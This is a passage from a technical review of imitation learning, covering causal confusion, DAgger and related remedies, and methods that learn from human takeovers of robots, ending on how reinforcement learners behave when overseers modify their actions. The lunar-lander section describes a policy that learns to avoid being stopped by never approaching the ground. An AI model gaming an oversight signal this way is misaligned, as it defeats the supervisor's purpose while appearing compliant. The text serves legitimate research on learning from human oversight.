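Here X is the observation and ⊙ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask. The finished network contains 2ⁿ policies, one per mask.

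One way to choose among them is to run them. The program picks a mask, runs its policy for a whole episode, records the total reward and repeats. A linear regression of reward on the mask gives each input a weight, and the program increasingly tries masks that keep high-weight inputs. In the end it keeps every input whose weight is positive.

The pedestrian illustration has two inputs, so there are four possible masks. Suppose the car earns one point for each step on which it brakes for a pedestrian or doesn't brake when none is there. The mask that keeps only the detector earns 900 points, and the other three earn 800 each. The regression gives a weight of +50 to the detector and −50 to the light, so the program drops the light.

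The regression also keeps the search manageable, because thirty inputs have over a billion possible masks but need only thirty weights. It assumes that each input adds a fixed amount to the reward regardless of which other inputs the policy receives, which may be false if two inputs are useful only together.

The other way is to ask the expert what they would do in the states where the policies disagree most. The program finds these states by running a mixture of the policies. It then favours masks whose policies predict the expert's answers.

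Both methods need inputs that separate the causes from everything else. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping the ball and the printed action would end up in different numbers. They showed that this separation matters by replacing each of MountainCar's three inputs with a blend of all three. The score after 30 trial episodes fell from −137 to −145, and the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

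### DAgger and the cost of compounding errors

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, is the standard remedy for a clone that drifts into unfamiliar states. In each of several rounds, the clone drives, the expert gives the action she would have taken in each state it reached, and the clone trains again on all the examples collected so far.

In the pedestrian illustration, the first round adds 200 steps with a pedestrian present and the light off, all labeled "brake". The retrained clone brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian. But it also still brakes whenever the light is on, so the first report, true or false, makes it brake permanently. The second round adds hundreds of steps with the light on and the label "don't brake", and after that the clone follows the detector.

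Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, restate the error bounds that Ross and colleagues proved. Suppose a task lasts T steps, a bad step costs at most 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert with probability ε on states from the expert's own runs. A single mistake may lead the clone to states that the log doesn't cover, where every remaining step could go wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability at most ε each time, and can spoil at most T steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

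T × ε × T = T²ε

With DAgger, ε is the rate of disagreement with the expert on the states the clone itself reaches, so it already includes errors that follow from earlier mistakes. The expected number of disagreements over T steps is therefore Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 bad steps for cloning and 0.1 for DAgger.

If the expert can take over after a wrong action and limit the extra cost of that action to u, the bound on the total extra cost is uTε. But some mistakes are irreversible, and then u can be as large as T, which makes DAgger's guarantee no better than cloning's.

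De Haan and colleagues found that their method of querying the expert beat DAgger on MountainCar and Hopper when both were limited to the same small number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But their method didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the score.

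Running the policies worked better. On MountainCar and Hopper, after tens of episodes, the clones performed nearly as well as those that had never received the previous action, and the method identified the true causes. On Pong and UpNDown it closed the gap completely, although both sets of clones used the compressed pictures, which lowered scores somewhat. Dropout, which *ChauffeurNet* uses to discourage copying of past motion, hides inputs at random during training but keeps them all when the policy acts. It helped less on MountainCar and Hopper, and of the three games it improved only UpNDown.

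Expert queries and DAgger require someone who can say what she would have done in a situation she didn't steer into, which is hard at driving speed. Some later variants let her take control instead. Running the policies requires a measure of reward and somewhere safe for bad policies to fail. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their remedy only in simplified settings that imitate the real problem.

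### The objection that nothing is hidden

Spencer and colleagues accept that clones learn to copy but deny that confounding is the reason. They define an observation and an action as confounded if P(action | observation) differs from P(action | do(observation)). The previous state and action influence both, but they argue that in these experiments the previous state and action are fully observed, and the clone receives everything the expert used.

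The illustration supports this. The driver brakes on 95% of the steps when the light is on, but would brake on only 20% if somebody had switched it on at random, so the light alone is badly misleading. But the clone also has the camera image. The driver brakes on all 200 steps with a pedestrian and on none of the others, so the light makes no difference given whether a pedestrian is there. The pedestrian is the common cause and is recorded in the log, so the learner can adjust for it, as it could for the coloured light at the door.

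Cloning therefore gives the right answer with unlimited data, a network that can represent the expert's rule, and full support, which means that every relevant combination of inputs occurs in the log (positivity applied to observations). The light and the pedestrian disagree on 20 of the 1,000 steps, so a clone with a perfect detector would fit every step only by ignoring the light.

On this account, the failure comes from limited data or a limited network. The clone has to make some errors, and it makes them where they matter little on the expert's runs. In the illustration, half of the copying clone's 20 errors in the log fall on the first step of a crossing. When the clone acts for itself, it misses the whole crossing if it misses that step. Spencer and colleagues describe the problem as covariate shift driven by feedback, because the clone's actions change its later inputs.

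They also reran several standard tasks with larger networks or longer training, and in some runs added the previous action as an input. Each clone learned from 25 demonstrations, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
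| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

Including the previous action no longer hurt scores on MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found clear harm. Scores still fell on Ant and Walker2d, but they varied so much between runs that the drops may be due to chance. The comparison leaves out Hopper and the Atari games, so it covers only part of the original evidence.

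Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that a clone could do badly even with unlimited data if the expert saw a cause that is missing from the log.

### Three regimes and ALICE

If covariate shift is the problem, the remedy depends on how well the expert's runs cover the states the clone will reach. In the easy regime, one of three that Spencer and colleagues distinguish, the network can represent the expert's rule exactly, so more data drives the error to zero. They place the usual benchmarks in this regime, which would explain why plain cloning does so well on them. In the hard regime, the network can't represent the rule and the clone reaches states that the expert never visited. The log has no examples of recovering from those states, so somebody has to query the expert again.

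They call the regime between these the Goldilocks regime. The network still can't represent the rule, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so the clone visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Cloning's extra cost is then at most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller. In the pedestrian illustration, the copying clone meets a pedestrian with the light off on 200 steps, compared with 10 in the log, so C is 20. With an error rate of 2% on the log and u equal to 1, the bound is 400 wrong steps in 1,000, and the clone makes 200.

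ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) is designed for this regime and needs a simulator but no further help from the expert. It runs the current clone in the simulator and estimates how much more often the clone reaches each recorded state than the expert did. It then retrains the clone with each example weighted by that ratio, and repeats. The ten examples of a pedestrian with the light off get a weight of 20, and the examples with the light on get a weight of 0, because the copying clone never brakes. The light is now off in every example with nonzero weight, so it no longer helps predict braking and the clone has to use the detector. Examples with the light on regain their weight once the clone starts to brake.

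If the estimated ratios are off by γ on average, the bound for ALICE is Tu(ε + γ), which no longer grows with C. Spencer and colleagues also analyse two variants that compare the states following the clone's actions with those following the expert's. But they report no task on which ALICE improves on cloning, because cloning left little room for improvement on their benchmarks. Large ratios are also a practical worry. In the illustration, ten examples carry as much weight as 200, so one mislabelled step among them would have a large effect.

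### Which evidence separates the two accounts

Masking the light should help on either account, so the success of the masks doesn't settle the dispute. In the tests of de Haan and colleagues, clones without the previous action came close to the experts' scores, even though they had less information than the clones that failed. This result is more telling, because if the failures had occurred because the log lacked something the expert knew, the clones with less information would have failed too.

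Given enough queries, DAgger succeeded on MountainCar and Hopper with the previous action still in the input, even though it never identifies which inputs are causes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until another network can't tell its runs from the expert's, learned about equally well on Hopper with and without the previous action. It needed about 1,500 episodes, whereas the masks needed tens. DAgger and GAIL both train the learner on the states it reaches, which was enough to remove the problem.

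So the objection looks right about the cause in these experiments, and "confounder" is a misleading name for variables the learner can observe. Knowing which inputs matter still saved a great many queries and episodes. It can also help where the log lacks a combination of inputs. ALICE can't increase the weight of a missing example, but a policy that ignores the light will act the same way whether the light is on or off, even in combinations the log lacks. Something other than the log must then justify the mask, such as a trial run, an expert's answer or knowledge of how the car works.

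### Discouraging copying and varying the start

Spencer and colleagues trace reports of imitators repeating their last action in steering back to 2006. A 2020 paper by Wen and colleagues, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, addresses the problem in tasks where a single observation isn't enough and the policy needs a history. As Spencer and colleagues describe the method, one network summarises the history while an opposing network trains it to remove all trace of the previous action. Wen and colleagues also tried the summarising network without its opponent, and in many of their tests it earned rewards similar to DAgger's. Spencer and colleagues take this as a sign that a better-chosen network can be enough. They also point out that a policy often needs to know its past actions to move smoothly, so removing all trace of them may make its movements less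 smooth.

A deliberate perturbation can identify misleading inputs without querying the expert or using rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the state in which each demonstration begins. Later in a run, almost all variables are correlated because they share a past. At the first step, they can be correlated only through how the run was set up, and drawing the starting state at random removes that correlation.

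The program examines each input at the first step, looking for a state variable, such as the angle of a pole, that is statistically related both to the input and to the expert's actions over the next few steps. If it finds none, it masks the input. A brake light at the start of a run is unrelated to where the pedestrian is, so the program would mask it.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the program will almost surely never mask a true cause. The proof assumes that the expert reacts only to inputs that reflect the underlying state, follows the same rule throughout, and responds within a known number of steps. The program may leave some misleading inputs unmasked. If the start is randomised, it still masks every misleading input it would have masked otherwise, and sometimes masks more.

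They tested this on two simulated tasks whose images included a mark showing the previous action. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the mark was a square that changed colour. In Reacher, which has a two-jointed arm, it was a moving dot. The masked clones did much better than ordinary ones on both tasks. On CartPole they did almost as well as clones trained with the mark painted over by hand. On Reacher they still did worse than those clones, probably because the network that compressed the images hadn't fully separated the dot from the arm.

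The method suits simulators and laboratories, where someone can set the starting state and record it exactly. Its cautious design also limits it. The speedometer reading at the start and a good driver's braking both depend on the car's real speed, so the program would keep the reading as an input. A clone could still learn to continue whatever its speed suggests it was doing before.

### Robots that follow the scene instead of the task

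Since 2025, much of the interest in such shortcuts has moved to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests three of them on packing a fast-food order. Every training demonstration starts with two burgers on the table, and the operator packs one before packing the fries, so the models only ever see the fries packed when one burger is left. When the testers started with a single burger, the models skipped it and reached for the fries. The paper gives no success rate for this test, so it is unclear how often this happened.

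Like the brake light, the burger count is an effect of an earlier action, but here feedback from the robot's own actions makes the shortcut work rather than fail. In an ordinary run, the robot packs a burger, sees one left and correctly turns to the fries. The shortcut fails only when someone else changes the count. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because they fit "pack a burger first" and "pack the fries when one burger is left" equally well. A few demonstrations that start with one burger would distinguish the two rules.

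The same models also failed when the testers changed the instruction. They had been trained to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink, and succeeded at these tasks 40% to 75% of the time. When instructed to pack fries and then a drink, they succeeded 0% to 15% of the time and tended to reach for the burger first, as in every demonstration.

On a real robot, the testers trained one of the models, π0.5, with 100 demonstrations that included putting a lemon and then a mangosteen into a basket. The robot went straight to the mangosteen and packed it if the lemon was missing, but often froze if the lemon was already in the basket. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes this to a conflict between the camera images, which showed a half-finished task, and the arm's joint readings, which matched the start of a task. That is plausible,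 and rerunning the test with the joint readings masked could help check it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, created a shortcut on purpose. In training, the robot saw one group of simulated tasks only from the left and another only from the right. In the test, they swapped the views. A standard model never completed the task it was told to do and scored 0.73 on a measure of how far it carried out the other group's task instead. The model did the task that had always gone with that angle in training, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure.

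Their method, DILL, learns from recordings with altered viewpoints, backgrounds and image quality. It trains one summary to stay the same when only the appearance changes and another to capture the appearance. The robot's policy must predict the first summary for the next few moments and base its actions partly on that prediction. Success with swapped views rose to 0.58, and the shortcut measure fell to 0.05.

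The altered recordings supply some of the missing combinations, so they could account for part of the gain. Kim and colleagues separate the effect of the recordings from that of the summaries in another test, which changes the camera, lighting, background or image noise. A model with the same design and altered recordings, but without the summaries, succeeded 38.2% of the time on average, against 69.1% for DILL. The summaries clearly help, but about half of that difference comes from noisy images, where the rates were 6.3% and 68.7%. The average therefore reflects tolerance of noise as much as avoidance of shortcuts.

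*CofactVLA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal confusion" more broadly, for any case in which a prominent object or familiar layout overrides the instruction. Its model computes each movement twice, once with the instruction and once without. It treats the movement computed without the instruction as the habit that the scene alone would trigger, and strengthens the part of the instructed movement that points in a different direction. The paper calls the visual cue a confounder, but the cue is in the camera image, so Spencer and colleagues' objection applies here too.

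Zhang and colleagues report that their model had a 69.1% success rate on a test with seven kinds of disturbance, compared with 53.6% for an earlier model, π0. They built theirs on the newer π0.5, so some of that gain may come from the better starting point. On the standard version of the test, they report 98.5% for their model and 96.9% for π0.5.

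## Human takeovers of robots

Many robots learn on the job while a person watches, ready to take over. The resulting log mixes the robot's choices with the person's, and a different process selects each part.

Suppose a delivery robot starts to drift off a path towards a tree. Its supervisor notices, waits a moment to see whether the robot will correct itself, then takes the joystick, steers it back to the path and lets go. The log typically contains the robot's position, the executed actions and a mark for the takeover, but leaves out much of what determined the actions and the takeover.

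| Part of the episode | What selects it | What is usually missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The robot's own errors | Conditions that its sensors can't detect |
| Growing doubt | What the supervisor sees and how far she trusts the robot | When she first noticed the drift |
| Delay | Her attention and her hope that the robot will recover | How long she waited, and why |
| Correction | Her skill and her idea of how to do the task | Where she was trying to go |
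| Return of control | Her judgement that the danger is over | What would have happened if she had let go earlier |

Supervisors often take over late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervised simulated cars. They sometimes didn't react in time, or saw a mistake developing and waited to see if the car would recover.

The log also can't show whether the robot would have hit the tree, because the supervisor took over first. The robot might have turned back by itself a moment later. After she lets go, the robot continues from a position she chose, so any later success is partly due to her.

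### The failures that takeovers remove

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 episodes, 100 are dangerous. Supervisors take over in 90% of the dangerous episodes and 5% of the safe ones. In dangerous episodes, the robot fails 20% of the time with a takeover and 60% of the time without one. In safe episodes, it fails 1% of the time either way.

| | Episodes | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, dangerous | 90 | 18 |
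| Takeover, safe | 45 | 0.45 |
| No takeover, dangerous | 10 | 6 |
| No takeover, safe | 855 | 8.55 |

If the log doesn't record which episodes were dangerous, its data show only that 13.7% of takeover episodes failed (18.45 of 135), compared with 1.7% of the others (14.55 of 865). As with the safety driver's takeovers earlier, this comparison makes takeovers look harmful even though they reduce failures. Always taking over would give a failure rate of 2.9% (0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1%), and never taking over would give 6.9%.

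Without takeovers, 54 of the 90 dangerous episodes in the top row would have failed. Only 18 did, so the supervisors prevented 36 failures, which appear in the log as successes. Dangerous episodes fail 24% of the time in the log, but would fail 60% of the time without a supervisor. A robot that plans from this log and then works alone will underestimate their risk of failure by more than half.

If the log did identify the dangerous episodes, the adjustment formula would recover the correct 2.9% and 6.9%. But the figure for dangerous episodes without a takeover would depend on just ten episodes, and there would be no such episodes if the supervisors had taken over whenever there was danger.

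Adjusting for a rough indicator of danger isn't enough to fix the comparison. Suppose a sensor raises a flag in 80% of dangerous episodes and 10% of safe ones, whether or not anyone takes over. Adjusting for the flag gives failure rates of 8.9% with takeovers and 2.0% without, which is closer to the truth but still makes takeovers look harmful. Withholding some takeovers at random would fix the comparison, but every five withheld in dangerous episodes would cause two more failures on average.

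### Copying the correction

The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to clone the supervisor's actions. In HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues, 2019), a version of DAgger, the supervisor takes control whenever she sees fit, and the robot trains on her actions until she hands control back. The timing of the takeover affects which situations get examples, but HG-DAgger doesn't otherwise use the timing. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that such methods assume near-optimal corrections.

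Two later methods also copy corrections but make some use of their timing. Intervention-weighted regression (2020) gives corrections extra weight in training because, according to *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), people tend to take over at a task's bottlenecks. Sirius (2023) trains on both the corrections and the robot's own actions, with different weights. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), Sirius treats a takeover both as a source of correct actions and as evidence of how far the person trusts the robot.

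A robot can learn the wrong behaviour even from a skilful correction. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy trained to imitate her correction learns emergency braking, when it would be better to avoid getting into that situation.

Many corrections aren't skilful either. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people with experience of remote control to supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. People controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of the about 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs. To judge the corrections, the team trained a reference policy and a value function for each task. The value function estimates how quickly the robot could finish after taking a given action in a given state.

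By this measure, the human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where 50% would mean people did no better than the robot. Human actions during takeovers implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. Three in ten takeovers left the robot further from finishing than it was at the start.

These figures depend on the accuracy of the value function, which may be unreliable in the awkward positions where takeovers tend to start. All eight participants also used a simplified control that couldn't rotate the gripper. Still, the gap between corrections and demonstrations is large, and it is evidence against the assumption behind HG-DAgger.

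### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Noticing a mistake is often easier than fixing it, so a supervisor's decision to take over may be more reliable than her corrections. In 2020, Spencer and colleagues introduced Expert Intervention Learning, which uses both. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the method learns a cost function that marks states shortly before a takeover as bad and states where the supervisor left the robot alone as good. The robot then copies the corrections while trying to keep the cost low. This assumes that the supervisor takes over promptly and that she is satisfied with the robot's behavior whenever she doesn't intervene.

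RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, drops the assumption that corrections are good. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and its only reward comes from takeovers:

reward = −1 on the step before a takeover, and 0 on every other step

The algorithm passes each penalty back to earlier steps, shrinking it by a fixed fraction at each step. If the penalty is −1 and the fraction is 10%, an action taken five steps before the penalised one has a value of −0.9⁵, or about −0.59, if it makes the takeover certain. The robot can therefore learn to slow down well before the safety driver would slam on the brakes.

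The method depends on the supervisor being more likely to take over after a bad action. To test how much this matters, Luo and colleagues simulated two kinds of supervisor. The value-based supervisor used a reference value function to compare its own action with the robot's. It took over with a probability of about 95% if its own action was better by more than a set margin, and about 5% otherwise. The random supervisor was equally likely to take over at every step.

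The scores below are for a robot hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. The first column gives the score the supervisor would get doing the whole task alone. With HG-DAgger, the supervisor took over when its action differed from the robot's by more than a threshold.

| Task and supervisor's own score | RLIF, value-based | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger |
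|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper, about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With value-based takeovers, RLIF far outperformed the weak supervisors it learned from. It did worse with random takeovers in every row, though only slightly for the walker with a strong supervisor.

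Takeovers are more likely when the robot is in danger, which distorts the comparison of failure rates. Random takeovers would be ideal for measuring what a takeover does, because danger couldn't influence them. But RLIF's reward is informative because takeovers are linked to danger, so random takeovers would be poor feedback for it, penalizing good and bad actions alike.

Luo and colleagues derive a bound on how far the robot can fall short of the best possible policy. Let V* be the value of the best policy, V(judge) the value of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement, and V(hands) the value of the policy behind her corrections. Then

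shortfall ≤ min(V* − V(judge), V* − V(hands)) + δε/(1 − γ)

where δ is the margin she tolerates, ε is a rate of disagreement between robot and supervisor, and γ is the discount per step. The robot can benefit from good judgement even if the corrections are clumsy. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only V* − V(hands).

The low-scoring simulated supervisors therefore had a large advantage, because their judgement could be much better than their movements. When Luo and colleagues made the reference value function less accurate, RLIF's results got worse. A person who drives badly may also be bad at telling when a robot is driving badly.

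Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF with a person supervising a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance, reaching a 100% success rate after six rounds of training that took 20 minutes in total. It reached a 95% success rate at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds.

### When people decide to take over

Real supervisors don't behave much like the value-based one. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the robot's actions just before a takeover scored about as well under the value function as its actions at other times. The takeovers stood out because progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The last action before a takeover may therefore deserve little of the blame that RLIF initially assigns to it.

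Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this finding into a rule that predicts a takeover when the robot's progress over the last several steps falls below a threshold. On held-out data, the rule caught 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action. But about five in six of its predicted takeovers didn't happen, so most of what prompts a person to act remains unexplained.

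*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a larger study, also found that recent history matters. It analysed 3,585 physical corrections by 120 people, who watched a robot arm put shapes into holes and could grab it at any time. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion predicted corrections better than one that used only the path's efficiency. Leaving out the distance to the goal often improved the predictions. This is some evidence against the idea that people react to stalled progress, although the model could still use whether the arm was heading towards the goal.

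Many participants waited until the arm had almost finished before correcting it. For earlier corrections, the timing helped the model infer where the person wanted the arm to go when its only other inputs were where they grabbed it and how they began to move it. Timing added nothing when the model was also given the point where the person let go, since that was usually very near the goal.

Supervisors' trust in a robot also affects when they take over. Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to wait longer as a robot improves, because they come to trust it to recover. But Wang and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. A fall in the number of takeovers during training could therefore come from a better robot, a more patient supervisor or both. Researchers can't distinguish these causes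 using a log that has no measure of the supervisor's attention.

### Learning from late takeovers

A late takeover shows the robot how to escape a crisis but not how to avoid one. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the supervisor to control the delay. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays.

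Delays also make it harder to tell which step was the mistake. If the supervisor waits 30 steps before taking over, the mistake could be at any of them, and many of the others may have been fine. Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, asks the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 (after a minor mistake) to 4 (when the robot has already crashed or she can't prevent it from failing).

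The ratings let the method compare stretches of driving. Suppose a supervisor takes over once the accumulated error passes her tolerance. If she takes over in one stretch at tolerance 3 and leaves another alone at tolerance 2, the error was above 3 in the first and at most 2 in the second, so the first was worse. With the tolerances reversed, the comparison would be inconclusive, because a distracted supervisor may leave bad driving alone. The method learns a cost for each state and action from many such pairs, then trains the robot to copy the corrections and keep the cost low.

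People supervised a car on a simulated highway. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Runs that ended early | Distance (simulator units) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 34% | 928 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 130 |

Zhu and colleagues think Expert Intervention Learning did poorly because it treats states with no takeover as good. With long delays, some of those states were already part of a developing accident, and the resulting policy drove the fastest and always crashed. The differences were smaller in other settings. At an intersection, 40% of runs ended early with the new method and 45% with HG-DAgger, and the cars completed the turn about equally often with both methods.

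Some of the gain on the highway came from unsupervised runs, which included failures that takeovers would normally prevent. Without data from these runs, 50% of the trained car's runs ended early instead of 34%. Crashes are harmless in a simulator, but a team with a real car would need another source of such failures. The method also relies on the supervisor giving honest ratings. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the ratings with the tolerance they had asked the supervisor to aim for, 58% of runs ended early.

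### Why avoiding takeovers doesn't determine a good policy

Interventions may give a robot little information about what it should do, even when the supervisor is prompt and attentive. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being stopped either by landing gently or by never going near the ground, and when trained with RLIF it learned to stay away.

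Their analysis describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. If each of these frequencies is a coordinate, every policy is a point, and together the points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Write d(s, a) for the frequency of action a in state s, and φ(s, a) for the chance that the supervisor steps in there. The takeover rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

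Because this is a weighted sum, the policies with the lowest takeover rate always form a face of the polytope, sometimes a single corner. If the supervisor steps in whenever the robot departs from the best action, the face is one point, and avoiding takeovers leads to the best policy. If she objects to only one action in one state, the face contains many policies, good and bad. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative her takeovers are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face.

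A one-step example with invented numbers shows what RLIF does on a large face. A lander can land, hover or dive, and the supervisor stops only dives. Before training on takeovers, it lands 60% of the time, hovers 10% and dives 30%. Any mixture of landing and hovering avoids all takeovers. The kind of reinforcement learning RLIF uses also favours varied actions, so the lander would end up landing half the time and hovering half the time. The supervisor would never take over, but the lander would land less often than before. More takeovers of the same kind wouldn't help, because the supervisor treats landing and hovering the same.

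Pronovost and colleagues call the task of improving a robot however informative its takeovers are Robust Intervention Learning. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps the robot close to its original policy π₀ while it learns to avoid takeovers. At each step, the new policy π receives

−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π, π₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' choices in that state, and ω is a small positive weight. In the illustration, as ω approaches zero, RIFT removes the dives and keeps the original 6 to 1 ratio of landing to hovering. The lander then lands 86% of the time.

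The result depends heavily on the original policy. If the original policy had landed 10% of the time and hovered 60% of the time, RIFT would end up landing only 14% of the time. Pronovost and colleagues prove that their objective never increases the takeover rate relative to the original policy, but this doesn't guarantee more success at the task. They confirmed this limit by starting from a policy that had learned only from the takeover penalty. That policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate.

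In simulated tests, RIFT outperformed RLIF most clearly when takeovers were uninformative and the original policy was good. It also handled delays better. RLIF still performed well when takeovers were highly informative. Every supervisor in these tests was a program that could only stop the robot, so the tests don't show how informative human takeovers are by this measure.

### Corrections for large robot policies

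A reward for completing the task would also distinguish landing from hovering. Q-OIL, which Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their study, uses such a reward and adds a bonus for every step under human control. The bonus encourages the robot to explore the actions people took, without assuming those actions were optimal.

Added carelessly, this bonus would create a perverse incentive. Reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier steps, so the mistakes that prompted a takeover would earn part of the bonus, and the robot could learn to get stuck. Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions, which train towards these targets:

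- task value = task reward + γ × next task value
- optimistic value = task reward + bonus + γ × next task value

The robot chooses actions using the optimistic value. Both targets use only the task value for future steps, so the bonus raises the value of the human's action but not the value of the steps that led to the takeover. In a simulated test with a single value function, results got worse as the bonus grew.

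Teegavarapu and colleagues applied Q-OIL to a pretrained vision-language-action model, training a small additional policy to adjust its movements. The comparison method differed only in the bonus. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, against 0% for the comparison method. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of ten attempts, against 30%. Training on the backpack task involved 17 takeovers, against 36 for the comparison method. These results are encouraging, but the tests were small, and the number of takeovers depends on the supervisor's patience as well as the robot's skill.

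Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of takeover timing on π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the lemon and mangosteen test. A program acting as the expert took over at one of six fixed moments in a simulated drawer task. All six training sets contained the same number of expert actions. After training, the model succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when it had waited until step 80. An early takeover fills much of the data with movements the robot can already do.

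Zhao and colleagues compared methods in 15 combinations of task and model, again with equal amounts of expert data. In 12 of them, takeovers triggered by failure led to lower success than complete demonstrations without takeovers. The team used the failure rule in place of human supervisors, who might have acted sooner.

In their own method, TimelyDAgger, the robot asks for help when its internal processing of the scene differs too much from its processing in successful demonstrations. It adjusts the threshold after each takeover. The request came too late if the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, and too early if the robot would have done the same as the expert. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations.

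Under this rule, no hidden variable determines when a takeover begins if the log includes the robot's score and the current threshold. However, the log doesn't show what the robot would have done after asking for help if no one had taken over. The automatic filter near a wall has the same strength and weakness.

Lin and colleagues address that gap with scheduled periods in which the robot must act without help, because help can make a weak policy look successful. Otherwise, their system, UniIntervene++, chooses between the robot's own policy and two automatic helpers. One helper steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration, and the other runs programmed movements. The policy passes an unassisted period if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. The periods get longer after several passes and shorter if the robot strays or a safety problem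 occurs.

On five real tasks, UniIntervene++ reached an average success rate of 89.7% with a human intervention rate of 0.8%. HIL-SERL, which relies on a person for all corrections, reached 83.7% with an intervention rate of 54%. The 0.8% doesn't include interventions by the automatic helpers, so the robot did less alone than that figure implies. A person can also take over during an unassisted period, which the system counts as a failed test even though the robot might have recovered.

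## Overseers who replace an agent's action during training

When a supervisor or filter overrides a single action, the log can pair what happened next with either the proposed action or the executed one. A model trained to imitate a driver who is correcting for deliberate perturbations needs the driver's own command as its label. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed rule. An agent trained on the proposed actions estimates a different quantity from one trained on the executed actions, so it may learn a different policy.

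Most agents whose actions are overridden during training receive an ordinary reward for the task, and an override affects them only by changing what happens next. RLIF is an exception because its only reward was a penalty for takeovers.

### Action values when something changes the action

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate an action value, written Q(s, a). This is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, discounted by γ per step. Each step brings a reward r and a new state s′, and the algorithm moves its old estimate towards a target. Two classic algorithms differ only in that target:

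- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action

Q-learning calculates its target as if the agent will next take the action that looks best, even if it takes a different one. In an ordinary task, both algorithms still learn the best policy if they try every action often enough and explore less over time.

When a supervisor overrides an agent, the action executed can differ from the one the agent's policy chose. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) represent this with a modified-action Markov decision process. It extends the standard Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount, by adding a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without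 overrides, this equals π(a | s). The function may depend on the whole policy, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects a policy before letting it act. It can also describe a worn motor or added exploration noise.

Langlois and Everitt then work out which policy each of four common objectives leads to.

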